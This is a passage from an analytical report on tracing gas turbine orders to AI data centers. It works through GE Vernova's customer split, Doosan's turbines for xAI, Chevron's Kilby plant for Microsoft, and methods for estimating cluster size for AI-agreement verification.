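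It is hard to tell from location which of the remaining orders are for AI. States with many data centers, or many on the way, account for 43% of American turbine orders for grid-connected plants, but they already took a large share before the AI boom. An order for a new plant in Texas is therefore weak evidence of a new cluster there.

### Published totals and private slot lists

The totals that GE Vernova and its rivals publish can show that demand is growing and roughly how fast. They can't link any particular turbine to a cluster, because each company adds up its orders before publishing them. Even the 20% figure for data centers depends on how GE Vernova classifies its customers.

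Each maker must also keep a list of who holds which place in its factory schedule. GE Vernova's would be fairly short, since about 100 customers account for the whole 116 GW. None of the three makers publishes its list, but sales contracts give a good idea of what it contains. Every entry needs a contracting party, a model, a number of machines and a delivery date. The site may be missing until the customer places a firm order, and the end user may never appear.

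Technical requirements could sometimes fill that gap. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) simulates an off-grid AI data center and finds that its gas turbines' output has to match the swings in the AI training load. At xAI's first Memphis cluster, demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. If a customer asks for turbines that can run without a grid and handle such swings, the maker can probably tell what the plant is for.

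Suppose a maker's list contained this entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Contracting party | Cedar Flat Energy LLC |
| Machines | Four 60-hertz heavy-duty turbines, 400 MW each, simple cycle |
| Status | Firm order |
| Delivery | Two in March 2029, two in September 2029 |
| Site | A county in West Texas |
| Operation | Off-grid |
| End user | Blank |

An analyst could estimate the size of the cluster in four steps:

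- **Generating capacity:** 4 × 400 = 1,600 MW.
- **Demand at the site:** With 30 to 70% more capacity than demand, the site draws about 940 to 1,230 MW.
- **Computing equipment:** Dividing by 1.4 to remove cooling and other overhead leaves about 670 to 880 MW.
- **Number of chips:** 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 MW with their servers, according to Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The cluster could run roughly 520,000 to 680,000 of them.

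The electrical estimate is fairly good, but the chip count is not, because a data center opening in 2029 won't be filled with H100s. Parshall calculates that one of Nvidia's newer liquid-cooled servers needs only about 0.66 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing power. With those servers, the same plant could support the equivalent of 1.0 to 1.3 million H100s. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips' performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If the opening slips by a year and the owner buys the latest chips, the same four turbines could run a cluster with about 60% more computing power.

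The turbine delivery dates show how soon the plant could start running. American gas plants used to take about 24 months to develop, including 18 months waiting for the turbine, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. That suggests about six months of work after delivery. At that pace, Cedar Flat's first two turbines could run by September 2029 and all four by March 2030. If the order were for a combined-cycle plant, which takes about two years to install, full output would not come until autumn 2031. A late transformer could delay any of these dates, since transformers now take three to four years to arrive as well.

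The cluster could open before these turbine start dates if its owner rents smaller generators for the first year or two, as xAI did in Memphis.

### Entries that would stay ambiguous

"Off-grid" is the most useful word in the Cedar Flat entry because it rules out a plant that sells to the public. Without it, Cedar Flat might be an ordinary power company hoping to profit from high Texas electricity prices, with no cluster. Or the plant might serve a data center next door and use the grid for backup, so it wouldn't need spare turbines and could support up to 1,140 MW of computing equipment. An analyst who knew only the buyer, the machines and the county would have to allow for anything from zero to 1,140 MW.

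A utility's order is even harder to trace to a data center. A single data center may have prompted it, but the turbine maker's order list would name only the utility, and the evidence of a link would be in the utility's contract with its customer.

Specialist power suppliers raise a similar problem. Companies such as VoltaGrid sell electricity to data centers under long-term contracts, and some suppliers lease out generators that they can later move. Holbrook and colleagues call them the new "BTM utilities" (BTM stands for behind-the-meter). A slot list would show the supplier's name instead of the AI company's, and machines from one order might end up at several sites.

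Other entries would be ambiguous. A developer may order turbines for an AI campus before it has a tenant, so there would be no end user to list yet. Slots also change hands, so an old copy of the list can be wrong. The easiest entries to interpret would be those in which an AI company, or a subsidiary that public records connect to it, orders turbines for a site where a data center already has permits.

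### Power equipment in proposals to verify AI agreements

Researchers who design ways to verify international agreements on AI face a related problem, since a government or company that breaks the rules might hide a large cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and sorted their policies by purpose. Five include monitoring power consumption to find hidden facilities, and a sixth, Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), mentions energy monitoring as a possibility. The policies that cover purchases and supply chains deal mainly with AI chips and the equipment used to make them. Koopmanschap and Barten's list has no category for orders of power equipment.

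Most of the proposals concern electricity that a data center is already using. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest getting grid data through espionage or installing devices to measure grid activity. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), unusually high power use at a facility would lead to an in-person inspection. Scher and Thiergart propose surveillance of off-grid generation as well as power grids. They also warn that a state could generate substantial power in secret, since some aircraft carriers' reactors already produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

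Baker and colleagues come closest to describing a slot list in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They suggest that data center suppliers' public statements and private documents could help reveal hidden AI data centers, because these buildings need many specialized components besides chips. A turbine maker's records would fit that description, although the passage doesn't mention turbines. They class this method among 15 that are "merely supplemental", either because they cover too little or because a determined violator could get around them.

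Work outside the treaty proposals doesn't consider using turbine orders to find clusters either, so nobody has yet tested this as a verification method. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026) treats the supply of electrical equipment for AI as a weakness that could hold AI back. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares company announcements with photographs of two sites, in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates, and finds inconsistencies.

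Turbine orders could still be useful where other methods are weak. Parshall relies on grid and customer meters and deliberately excludes off-grid power. An off-grid cluster wouldn't appear in the grid's data, but its owner would have had to buy generators from someone.

Slot lists would be useful only for very large clusters. The draft treaty requires registration of clusters above 16 H100s, which draw about 26 kilowatts with cooling by Parshall's estimate. At that rate, one 400 MW turbine could supply about 250,000 H100s, more than 15,000 times the treaty's threshold. Satellites can already find facilities that size, since Koopmanschap and Barten consider them reliable for anything above about 10 MW that nobody has tried to hide. A slot list could add several years' warning and the name of a buyer. A government that knew inspectors were reading the lists could stay off them by ordering piston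 engines from some of the dozens of other manufacturers.

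## The case that the backlogs mostly reflect other customers

GE Vernova's description of its own customers is the best argument against reading its order book as a list of AI power plants. In July 2026 Strazik told investors that about 80% of the orders came from traditional customers, mostly utilities, and 20% were for data centers. If that is right, most of the turbines under contract are not for data centers, and without evidence to the contrary, an unnamed order probably isn't either.

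### GE Vernova's 80/20 split

On its second-quarter call in July, GE Vernova gave its total gigawatts under contract, then mentioned about 100 customers in 26 countries, "of which approximately 80% are traditional customers and 20% are for data centers". The percentages could refer to the gigawatts or to the customers. ServerNews read the October version of the figure as a share of the roughly 100 buyers, which would mean about 20 data center operators. *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (Ehsan, 2026) also refers to customers.

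On its April call, GE Vernova split its contracts by capacity. It said about 80% of its "total gigawatts under contract" were with traditional customers and the rest were "explicitly supporting data centers". Strazik repeated later in the call that about 20% of the 100 GW was "direct to the data centers". The July wording looks like a looser version of the same statement.

The difference matters because some customers order far more than others. The table shows how much of a 116 GW total data centers could account for if they were 20 out of 100 customers.

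| Average data center customer's order, compared with other customers' | Data center capacity | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 13 GW | 11% |
| The same | 23 GW | 20% |
| Twice as large | 39 GW | 33% |
| Four times as large | 58 GW | 50% |

Based on a count of customers alone, data centers could therefore have anywhere from a ninth to half of the order book. Using their share of gigawatts instead gives about 23 GW, regardless of the number of customers.

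In 2025, the head of GE Vernova's gas power business called data centers one of the smaller parts of demand, which may have meant a share below 20%. The 20% figure has barely changed in 2026. In a May investor interview published by GE Vernova (2026), Strazik called the backlog "20%, 25% data center in nature", and in October the company again put the share at 20%. The total backlog grew from 100 GW in March to 122 GW in September. If the data center share stayed at 20%, it grew from 20 to about 24 GW, accounting for about 4 of the 22 GW of growth.

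That calculation is sensitive to rounding. If "about 20%" covers anything from 17.5 to 22.5%, data center capacity may not have grown at all, or it may have grown by 10 GW, nearly half of the total increase. A steady 20% is therefore weak evidence about who signed the most recent agreements. In April GE Vernova was also negotiating framework agreements that would commit customers to taking turbines over five years in the early 2030s, though nobody had signed one. If a hyperscaler, one of the few companies that run very large data centers, agreed to take 10 GW in a single deal, data centers' share of the July total would rise from 20 to 26%.

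GE Vernova also has a reason to prefer a low number. Shareholders worry that AI spending could collapse, and Ehsan argues that a customer base made up mostly of utilities should protect the company's revenue if it does. When the interviewer asked in May whether the boom was a three- to five-year wave of data center spending or something broader, Strazik began his answer with the 20 to 25% figure. The figure may still be right, but outsiders can't check it without a customer list.

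### Who the other customers are

The strongest support for the 80% is demand in particular countries. In April GE Vernova had reservations for three projects in Vietnam, totaling 4.8 GW, that would burn imported liquefied natural gas. They made up almost 9% of all its reservations and were about a quarter as large as its entire data center business in gas turbines. In Taiwan the company has more than 10 GW of its large H-class turbines in operation or on the way. Strazik also described demand in Saudi Arabia, new contracts in Qatar, and talks in Mexico, where the government is rebuilding the grid.

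American customers have contributed more to the recent growth. The transcript of the January 2026 earnings call (MarketBeat, 2026) attributes the jump from 62 to 83 GW in late 2025 "primarily" to US demand, followed by agreements in the Middle East, Vietnam and Taiwan. US demand comes from data centers, but also from utilities with other reasons to buy. At its December 2025 investor meeting, GE Vernova listed among these reasons new factories, the electrification of buildings and, later, the electrification of transport. It also said that utilities' spare capacity above peak demand is shrinking, though new data centers are partly responsible for that.

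At the same meeting, the company's chief financial officer, Ken Parks, linked heavy-duty turbines to growing demand for steady generation in North America and the Middle East. He linked aeroderivatives and smaller units to "bridge power" for data centers, meaning a temporary supply until something permanent is ready. If data center customers buy a disproportionate number of small machines, their share of heavy-duty slots is below 20%. But in July Strazik described buyers who run aeroderivatives until their heavy-duty turbines are in place, so one campus can account for orders of both types.

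The IEA found that data centers' own plants took more than half of American turbine investment in early 2026. This is compatible with the 80/20 split because the two figures measure different things. The IEA counted one quarter's new orders in the United States, in dollars and across all makers, while GE Vernova's 20% covers everything it has under contract worldwide, in gigawatts. If half of its 116 GW were for American customers and that half included all the data center capacity, data centers would have 23 of the 58 American GW, or 40%, but still 20% of the worldwide total. The American share is only an assumption, but the example shows that a worldwide average is a poor guide to American orders.

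### Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi

Siemens Energy's most recent description of its customers is harder to use because it doesn't separate data center operators from customers in the Middle East. Together, the two groups accounted for about half of turbine orders in the quarter the company reported in August 2026.

Siemens Energy took 15 GW of orders that quarter. If the share refers to capacity, the two groups ordered about 7.5 GW. Data centers would account for 5 GW, or a third of all orders, if they bought two-thirds of that, and 2.5 GW, or 17%, if they bought one-third. GE Vernova's 20% falls within this range, so the two companies could have a similar mix of customers, or data centers could make up a considerably larger share of Siemens Energy's orders. Either way, about half of the orders came from customers in neither group, and a single quarter may not be typical of the 69 GW backlog.

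ServerNews reports that Mitsubishi is modernizing its turbine production to meet demand from AI data centers, but there is no figure for data centers' share of its backlog. Companies expand factories based on the additional orders they expect, so data centers could be the reason for the expansion and still account for a minority of the turbines already on order.

### The $5 billion of data center orders

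GE Vernova received more than $5 billion of data center orders in the first half of 2026, a widely repeated figure that makes data centers look like larger turbine customers than they are. Those orders were for electrical equipment from its Electrification division, while its Power division sells the gas turbines.

The division booked $2.4 billion in data center orders in the first quarter and $2.7 billion in the second. The total for all of 2025 was just over $2 billion, more than triple the year before, according to GE Vernova (2026). Two hyperscalers also made deals for electrical equipment in the third quarter. One signed the company's first agreement for medium-voltage backup power units, and the other ordered a new type of transformer.

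Some press coverage makes it easy to confuse data center orders for electrical equipment with orders for turbines. *Data centers order more power equipment than ever before* (Storrow, 2026) correctly describes the first-quarter orders as electrical equipment, but the line under the headline refers to a sales surge for "gas turbines and other components". Ehsan writes that data center orders "across the company" have passed $6 billion in 2026. That figure is probably the Electrification total with another quarter added, since it continues from $5.1 billion. A company-wide total would include turbines for data centers and should be considerably higher.

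The mistake affects the estimated customer mix as well as the dollar amount. Data centers accounted for $5.1 billion, or 38%, of the $13.4 billion that Electrification booked in the first half, which is nearly twice their share of gas turbine capacity.

Most of the first-quarter orders were for substation equipment outside the data center. A data center that takes all its power from the grid also needs a substation, so these orders are not evidence of a power plant. They may even be evidence that most data centers are not buying turbines. Strazik estimates that GE Vernova can currently sell a data center roughly $300 million of electrical equipment per gigawatt. At that rate, $5.1 billion would equip 17 GW. Customers signed 41 GW of turbine agreements in the same six months, and 20% of that is only about 8 GW.

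This comparison is rough. An analyst on the July call suggested that customers were spending well above the company's earlier estimate of $200 to $300 million per gigawatt. At about $600 million per gigawatt, the two capacities would be equal.

One kind of electrical order does connect generating equipment to a particular data center. In early 2026 GE Vernova sold its first energy management system for a data center. The system is mostly software and controls that coordinate the data center's demand with its generators, and the same project includes gas power equipment from GE Vernova. The company received a second order for the system in April, but it didn't name the customers.

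### Turbines that utilities buy for data centers

The main objection to the 80/20 split is that "traditional" describes the customer, not how the electricity is used. Entergy is a traditional customer, but it is building gas plants because Meta is building its Hyperion campus. Louisiana's utility regulator approved the first three plants, totaling about 2.3 GW, in August 2025. GE Vernova's phrase "direct to the data centers" suggests the company would count turbines for such plants in the 80%, although Strazik did not explain on the calls how orders are classified.

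An order of that size equals 2% of GE Vernova's July total, so ten similar utility projects would double data centers' share. The general calculation is simple:

**Total data center share = 20% + (80% × the share of traditional capacity bought for data centers)**

If utilities and other traditional customers bought a quarter of their turbines to serve data centers, data centers' total share would be 40%. It would reach half if they bought 37.5% for that purpose.

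That condition is hard to meet, because many traditional customers are in countries such as Vietnam and Saudi Arabia, where American data centers don't affect what utilities buy. Suppose half of the traditional capacity is American and only that half could serve data centers. Three-quarters of the capacity ordered by American utilities and power producers would then have to be for data centers for AI to account for half of the order book. This could be true of recent orders in a few states, but it is a lot to assume for the whole country. The objection is a reason to put AI's share of demand above 20%, but not to conclude that AI is the main source.

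Turbines ordered by a utility are harder to trace to a particular customer because the utility plans for all of its customers at once. It adds up existing demand, expected growth and the capacity it will lose when old plants close, then orders enough generation to cover the total. A turbine is "for" Meta's Hyperion data center only if Entergy would not have ordered it without Meta, and testing that requires Entergy's forecasts.

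A plant's location may not reveal its connection to a data center either. Two of the first three plants are in Richland Parish, in the same part of northeastern Louisiana as Hyperion, but the third is in St. Charles Parish, near New Orleans, on the other side of the state. An analyst who knew only where the third plant's turbine was delivered would have no reason to connect it with Meta. The connection appears in Entergy's application to the regulator, where the utility explained why it wanted the plants.

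Entergy's other customers will also use electricity from these plants. When one is down for maintenance, other power stations can supply Hyperion. If Meta used less power than it expected, Entergy could sell the surplus or close an older plant. A plant that supplies an off-grid cluster has no other customer, so its size is much better evidence of the cluster's size.

### The chance that an unnamed slot is for a data center

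Based on GE Vernova's split, and with no other information, an average slot has a 20% chance of being directly for a data center, or odds of 1 to 4. If an analyst then learns that the buyer is American and not a utility, the estimate should rise, because such buyers are more common among data center customers than among the rest. The ratio of those two frequencies, called the likelihood ratio, determines how much it should rise.

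No maker publishes the frequencies, so the ones used here are illustrative. Assume that 80% of data center slots belong to American buyers that are not utilities. Assume that the same is true of 10% of other slots, whose buyers would mostly be independent power producers and industrial companies. The likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 10 = 8, and the calculation is:

**Odds of 1 to 4 × 8 = 2 to 1, or a 67% chance**

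One fact has made an unlikely explanation the most likely one, but the result depends heavily on the second assumption. If American buyers that are not utilities hold 20% of the other slots, the ratio falls to 4 and the chance is 50%. If they hold only 5%, the ratio is 16 and the chance is 80%.

The table uses the same method to show what the Entergy objection changes. It divides 100 equal-sized slots among three kinds of buyer, keeping the original assumptions and also assuming that American utilities hold 40 of the slots and bought half of those to serve data centers.

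| Buyer | Slots | Directly for a data center | For a data center through a utility | Chance of either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, not a utility | 24 | 16 | 0 | 67% |
| American utility | 40 | 0 | 20 | 50% |
| Foreign | 36 | 4 | 0 | 11% |
| All buyers | 100 | 20 | 20 | 40% |

Counting utilities' purchases doubles the overall data center share from 20 to 40%, but the estimate for an American buyer that isn't a utility stays at 67%, because the additional data center slots all belong to utilities. A utility's order has an even chance of being for data centers, so an analyst would need the utility's regulatory filings to do better than guess.

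Further facts about a slot would change the estimate again, but the analyst can't simply multiply their likelihood ratios, because the facts are not independent. An off-grid plant, for example, is unlikely to belong to a utility, so learning that a plant is off-grid adds less if the analyst already knows that the buyer is not a utility.

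## Can the buyer behind a turbine order be identified?

Even a good estimate of the chance that an unnamed buyer's order is for a data center doesn't show whose data center it is, but the buyer's name sometimes becomes public later. The best-documented case involves Doosan Enerbility of South Korea, a maker outside the big three. Between October 2025 and March 2026, it announced three orders for large gas turbines from American customers without naming them. The customer for the first two orders is now public, but people can still only guess who placed the third.

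### Doosan's turbines for xAI

On October 13, 2025, Doosan announced its first gas turbine export, two 380 MW machines for a customer The Asia Business Daily described as "a major American information technology (IT) company". Doosan planned to deliver both by the end of 2026. On December 17, it announced three more for the same customer, with one to be delivered in 2027 and two in 2028. Doosan said the customer would use these three in data centers it was building.

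Doosan had to disclose the second order because it exceeded 2.5% of the company's annual revenue of 16.2 trillion won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Doosan Enerbility Secures Additional Order for Three Gas Turbines*. The three turbines therefore cost at least 406 billion won. But a Korean company can keep parts of a disclosed contract confidential. The form used in Samsung's *Single Sale and Supply Contract* (2025), a disclosure about a large chip order, has a line for the counterparty and further lines for the reason and period if the company withholds information. Samsung named Tesla as the counterparty but withheld some information until the end of 2033, citing business confidentiality.

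A rule based on the seller's revenue also covers fewer orders at bigger companies. If an order for three turbines crosses the threshold at Doosan, an order for more than 20 at the same price each might not cross it at a maker with ten times the revenue.

xAI was an obvious candidate from the start. By September 2025 it had 460 MW of smaller gas turbines running or under construction around Memphis, as Tom's Hardware's *xAI's new gas turbine facility* reported, and few other American technology companies were known to be building their own power plants at that speed. Park (2026), in *Doosan chair heads to US*, describes the link to xAI as a widespread rumor. In early January 2026 SemiAnalysis posted on X that xAI had bought "five additional" 380 MW turbines from Doosan, and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, replied "True". Doosan had announced exactly five for this customer, so "additional" presumably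 means on top of the turbines xAI already had.

Doosan itself named the customer nine months later. On October 6, 2026, it held a ceremony at its Changwon factory for a 380 MW turbine that was ready to ship, and representatives of SpaceXAI (xAI is now part of SpaceX) attended, according to 고 (2026), in *두산에너빌, 美 스페이스XAI에 가스터빈 수출…출하식 개최*. Both companies had by then confirmed the sale, but neither had said where in the United States the turbine was going. Doosan described the destination only as an energy infrastructure project.

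On March 6, 2026, Doosan announced an order for seven more 380 MW gas turbines from "an American company", which will receive one a month from May 2029 at a data center it is building, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Doosan Enerbility Secures Additional Gas Turbine Export to US*. On March 18 it announced an order for two 370 MW steam turbines, also for an American company's data center.

| Doosan's order | What Doosan disclosed about the buyer | Inferred buyer | Confirmation |
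|---|---|---|---|
| Two gas turbines, October 2025 | Large US technology company | xAI | Musk, January 2026; Doosan, October 2026 |
| Three gas turbines, December 2025 | Same company as in October | xAI | Musk, January 2026 |
| Seven gas turbines, March 2026 | US company building a data center | xAI | None |
| Two steam turbines, March 2026 | US company with a data center | xAI | None |

Inferences like those in the last two rows are easily reported as facts. The Asia Business Daily's *[Market Focus] Doosan Enerbility Rises 3% on First U.S. Steam Turbine Order* calls xAI the "presumed" buyer of the steam turbines, but its next sentence states without qualification that Doosan had contracted to supply 12 gas turbines for xAI's data center. Musk confirmed only five. An analyst who relied on that sentence would credit xAI with 4,560 MW of Doosan turbines instead of 1,900 MW. Enerdata's *Doosan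 Energy will supply 2.7 GW of gas turbines* identifies the buyer of the other seven only as an "undisclosed US company".

There is some circumstantial evidence for the inference. In a 2x1 combined-cycle plant, the steam turbine adds about half of the two gas turbines' combined output. Two of Doosan's gas turbines produce 760 MW, and each steam turbine produces 370 MW, or 49% of that, so it is the right size for a pair. Neither five nor seven gas turbines can be divided into pairs, but twelve make six pairs. In May, Doosan won an order for four more steam turbines of the same size (홍, 2026, *텍사스 AI 전력시장 열린다⋯두산에너빌리티, 美 가스터빈 기회*), which brought the total to six, one for each pair.

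Doosan's figures fit this theory poorly. 김 (2026), in *두산에너빌리티, 美 가스터빈 공급 '첫발'···엔시날 수주 이어질까*, cites investor materials in which Doosan counts 12 gas and six steam turbines ordered from North America, but lists only seven gas and two steam turbines as orders for data centers. The data center count matches the two March orders and leaves out the five turbines for xAI, so it may cover only 2026. In that case, the four steam turbines ordered in May have some other use, and the neat pairing is a coincidence. Doosan also said in December that its customer was the same as before, but didn't say so in March. xAI is still the most likely single candidate for the seven turbines, but the evidence isn't good enough to add 2,660 MW to its known capacity.

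### Converting xAI's turbines into chips

SemiAnalysis's post also estimated what the five turbines could run: more than 600,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, or more than 350,000 of the newer VR200. Musk's "True" could cover those numbers too, but it is more natural to read it as confirming the purchase. The estimate can be checked by dividing the capacity by the number of chips:

**5 × 380 MW = 1,900 MW; 1,900 MW ÷ 600,000 = 3.2 kW per GB200**

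That looks high. According to 3DTested's *OpenAI follows Elon Musk's lead*, 986 MW of turbines at another site could power nearly 500,000 GB200 chips, or about 2 kW each. At that rate, xAI's five turbines would power about 950,000 chips, well over 1.5 times SemiAnalysis's estimate.

Spare capacity and cooling can explain the gap. If each chip and its share of the server draw 2 kW before cooling, 600,000 chips draw 1,200 MW. If one of the five turbines is a spare, the other four supply 1,520 MW, which leaves 320 MW, or 27% of the computing load, for cooling and other overhead. If overhead is instead 40% of the computing load, which is typical in Texas, four turbines would support about 540,000 chips and all five would support about 680,000. SemiAnalysis's figure of 600,000 lies between these, so it is a reasonable estimate for one off-grid site.

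Neither Doosan nor Musk has said that there is only one site. If xAI put three turbines at one off-grid site and two at another, each site would need its own spare. Only three turbines would then run at full load, and the number of chips would fall to about 410,000. A grid connection at either site would raise that number. Deliveries also continue into 2028, so much of the cluster may use newer chips. SemiAnalysis's two figures imply that a VR200 needs 1.7 times as much power as a GB200. The buyer, the turbines and the delivery years are all public in this case, but the number of chips is still uncertain by more than a factor of two.

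### Chevron's turbines and Microsoft's data center

xAI both ordered the turbines and runs the chips, so identifying the buyer also identified the chip operator. The oil company Chevron has ordered turbines from GE Vernova for a data center that Microsoft will operate, and the buyer's and operator's names became public at different times.

Chevron publicized its purchase at the reservation stage. In January 2025 it announced a venture with GE Vernova and the investment firm Engine No. 1 to build power plants next to data centers, and said the partners had secured seven GE Vernova 7HA turbines under a slot reservation agreement (Chevron, 2025). The announcement disclosed the buyer and the turbines' general purpose, but it gave the location only as "the U.S. Southeast, Midwest and West regions" and named no user. In March Chevron's chief executive, Mike Wirth, told an industry conference that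 deliveries should begin in 2026 and that the company expected to sell power in late 2027, according to S&P Global.

The location came from Chevron's application for a state tax break, filed through a subsidiary called Energy Forge One LLC. The Texas Comptroller approved the application for recommendation in January 2026. California Insider reports that, according to the application, Chevron had ordered seven GE Vernova turbines and would use five of them in West Texas.

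In its air permit application, as summarized by the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, the state's environmental regulator, Energy Forge One asks to build a new gas turbine plant, the "Kilby site", near Pecos in Reeves County. The commission's *Notice of Receipt of Application and Intent to Obtain Air Permit* gives driving directions from the junction of US 285 and Interstate 20, southeast on the highway for about 16 miles and then along two smaller roads for another 10. The directions are precise enough to find the plot on a satellite image and watch for construction.

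The connection to Chevron depends on recognizing two names, Energy Forge One and Kilby. Energy Forge One appears in Chevron's tax application, and both names appear in the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's June 10, 2026 notice of a public meeting. On June 22, Chevron (2026) announced that its wholly owned subsidiary Energy Forge One had signed a 20-year agreement to supply a Microsoft data center from a plant called Project Kilby.

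Microsoft's role therefore became public almost 17 months after the turbine reservation. Chevron now expects first power in 2028, so outsiders will have known the user for between 18 months and two and a half years when the plant starts. But the first turbines may have been due at about the time the public learned about Microsoft, if GE Vernova kept to the 2026 dates that Wirth gave. By contrast, outsiders knew about xAI nine months before its first Doosan turbine was ready to ship, and one to three years before the remaining three are due.

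The Kilby announcement also shows why it helps to compare documents. Chevron gives the plant's capacity as about 2,670 MW, mostly from large GE Vernova turbines and the rest from smaller ones made by Solar Turbines, a Caterpillar subsidiary. S&P Global gives 550 MW for each 7HA, but at that rating the plant's five 7HAs would produce 2,750 MW, more than the whole plant. The 550 MW figure probably includes output from a steam turbine. At about 400 MW each in simple cycle, the five would supply about 2,000 MW, or three-quarters of the total, which fits Chevron's description.

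The remaining two of the seven turbines could produce about another 800 MW, but neither the Kilby announcement nor the tax application assigns them to a site. Public records therefore account for only part of this order, even though it is well documented.

Turbine orders from Fermi America, a private developer whose equipment includes gas turbines from Siemens Energy, are easier to link to a site. Fermi announced its campus, Project Matador, in June 2025. According to World Nuclear News' *Fermi enlists Korean firms for Texan reactors*, the campus is in Amarillo, Texas, in partnership with the Texas Tech University System, and Fermi intends to supply it from behind the meter, partly with four nuclear reactors. A developer looking for tenants and investors has good reason to publicize its site, so a turbine order in Fermi's name points directly to Amarillo, though it doesn't identify the tenant.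 Chevron's customer was just as hard to identify in January 2025, even though Chevron's own involvement was widely known.

### How outsiders trace equipment

Most data center plants get less publicity than these, and finding them takes systematic work. The research firm Cleanview has described a method that starts with a site and works toward the machines, the reverse of a search that starts with a turbine order.

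The first step is to find the data center. Grid operators publish lists of power plants waiting to connect, but no similar public list exists for data centers. Virtually all data centers have backup diesel generators, which often require a state permit, so Cleanview uses these permits to find them. Virginia, for example, publishes the air permits it issues. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* lists state environmental permits first among its recommended sources.

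The second step is to find out what will supply the power. Cleanview reviewed hundreds of permit documents, US securities filings, utility filings and press releases. Air permits were particularly useful because they often list turbine models and their capacities. Regulators need to know what equipment will burn the gas to assess a plant's pollution, so a developer that tells the press only about "on-site power" may have to give the permitting office a full equipment list.

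A securities filing can disclose a supply contract that matters to investors, and a utility filing can identify the customer that prompted a new plant, as Entergy's did with Meta. Satellite images show whether construction has started and can reveal equipment that has arrived. However, turbine halls look much alike from above, and an image doesn't show who ordered the machines.

Equipment lists have confirmed at least one earlier attempt to trace turbines. SemiAnalysis had reported 12 turbines of about 16 MW at xAI's first Memphis cluster and seven of more than 35 MW across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. According to Tom's Hardware, lists from legal disclosures matched those numbers. The match is a useful check on SemiAnalysis, whose evidence is mostly behind a paywall, but those turbines were already on site or on the way, and turbines that will ship in 2029 are harder to trace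 correctly.

Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* identified 46 data centers that plan to generate their own power behind the meter. They average 1.2 GW each and total 56 GW, which Cleanview estimates is about 30% of all planned data center capacity in the United States. Developers announced 90% of the projects, or about 50 GW, in 2025, according to the American Public Power Association. The association also quotes Cleanview's chief executive, Michael Thomas, who was skeptical of many projects because developers often pursue several sites and intend to build only one.

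Other organizations have since published counts with different boundaries:

| Count | Projects | Capacity | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanview, first report | 46 data centers | 56 GW | Data centers planning power behind the meter |
| Cleanview, later data | 57 plants | 73 GW | Off-grid gas plants, proposed or under construction |
| Environmental Integrity Project, mid-2026 | 74 plants | – | Planned gas plants connected directly to data centers |
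| Global Energy Monitor, August 2026 | – | 189 GW | Gas plants in development mainly to serve data centers |

The second row comes second-hand from the blog Live in the Future, which repeats data that Cleanview gave to Reuters. The third row comes from the Environmental Integrity Project's *The Power Behind AI* (2026), which counts 71 new plants and three expansions.

The last total, 189 GW, is more than three times the first, partly because it is newer. *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (Martos, 2026) reports that it is almost twice the January figure, which was therefore a little under 100 GW. Martos's definition is also wider. It covers all dedicated generation, not only behind-the-meter plants, and includes projects as soon as they are announced. Only 16.9 GW of the 189 GW was under construction.

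### Plants with no named manufacturer

Martos also found that more than half of the data center projects have no named manufacturer for their turbines or engines. Outsiders therefore can't use public information to match most of the plants they find to a manufacturer's order book.

Martos measures that share by number of projects, and only the worldwide figure (two-thirds of all gas plants in development) by capacity. If the data center share were the same by capacity, more than 95 GW of the 189 GW would have no known supplier. The amount could be lower if the projects with named suppliers are mostly large.

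A name may be missing because the developer hasn't ordered any turbines, or because it has bought them without saying so. In the second case, some maker's backlog contains an order that outsiders can't connect to the plant. The first is probably more common, since so many projects are at an early stage. But Doosan's March order for seven turbines shows the second problem from the maker's side. The order is public and binding, and it must be for some American data center, but outsiders can't tell which one.

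An analyst could try to match such orders with plants by size and date. Seven 380 MW turbines produce 2,660 MW in simple cycle, or about 4 GW with steam turbines. Deliveries run from May to November 2029, so the plant should open in late 2029 or after. The candidates would be American data center plants of that size and start date with no named manufacturer. The list would be long and incomplete, because nearly a quarter of the projects in Martos's data have no named start year either.

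Matching orders to plants by size can also produce convincing mistakes. In October 2026 the South Korean and American governments announced Project Star, a $22.3 billion combined-cycle plant at Encinal, Texas, that will supply an adjacent 5 GW AI campus and sell surplus power to the grid. Its planned capacity is 6,472 MW, and its first phase should start in 2029. All of Doosan's North American orders, for 12 gas and six steam turbines, total 6,780 MW, within 5% of the plant's planned capacity. The orders look like a match for the plant because the supplier is Korean, the plant is Korean-backed, the capacities are similar and the delivery date is in 2029.

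The turbine orders and Project Star are separate. 홍 reports that Project Star has no confirmed equipment supplier and that Doosan considers it too early to discuss taking part. Months earlier, Musk had confirmed that five of the 12 gas turbines were xAI's. Without those two facts, an analyst could easily have assigned almost 7 GW of turbines to the wrong project.

Project Star is also the reverse of the March order in what is public. Its site, capacity, schedule and developers (Related Companies and NextEra Energy Resources) are known, as is Lewis Energy Group's role in providing land, gas and water. The turbine maker is not known because there is no contract yet. Early tracing works from the plant side for a project like this one and from the order side for Doosan's, but a plant and an order can be linked only when someone publishes a document that mentions both.

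### Companies between the turbine maker and the AI user

The company named on a turbine order often will never run an AI model. Sometimes the purpose is secrecy. Cleanview describes data center projects as "famously secretive" and gives the example of Meta, which operated behind a holding company called Wildcat LLC. Live in the Future reports that Ohio lawmakers have made it a crime for public officials to disclose details of data center projects. If so, a permit office there could hold the relevant documents but be unable to discuss them.

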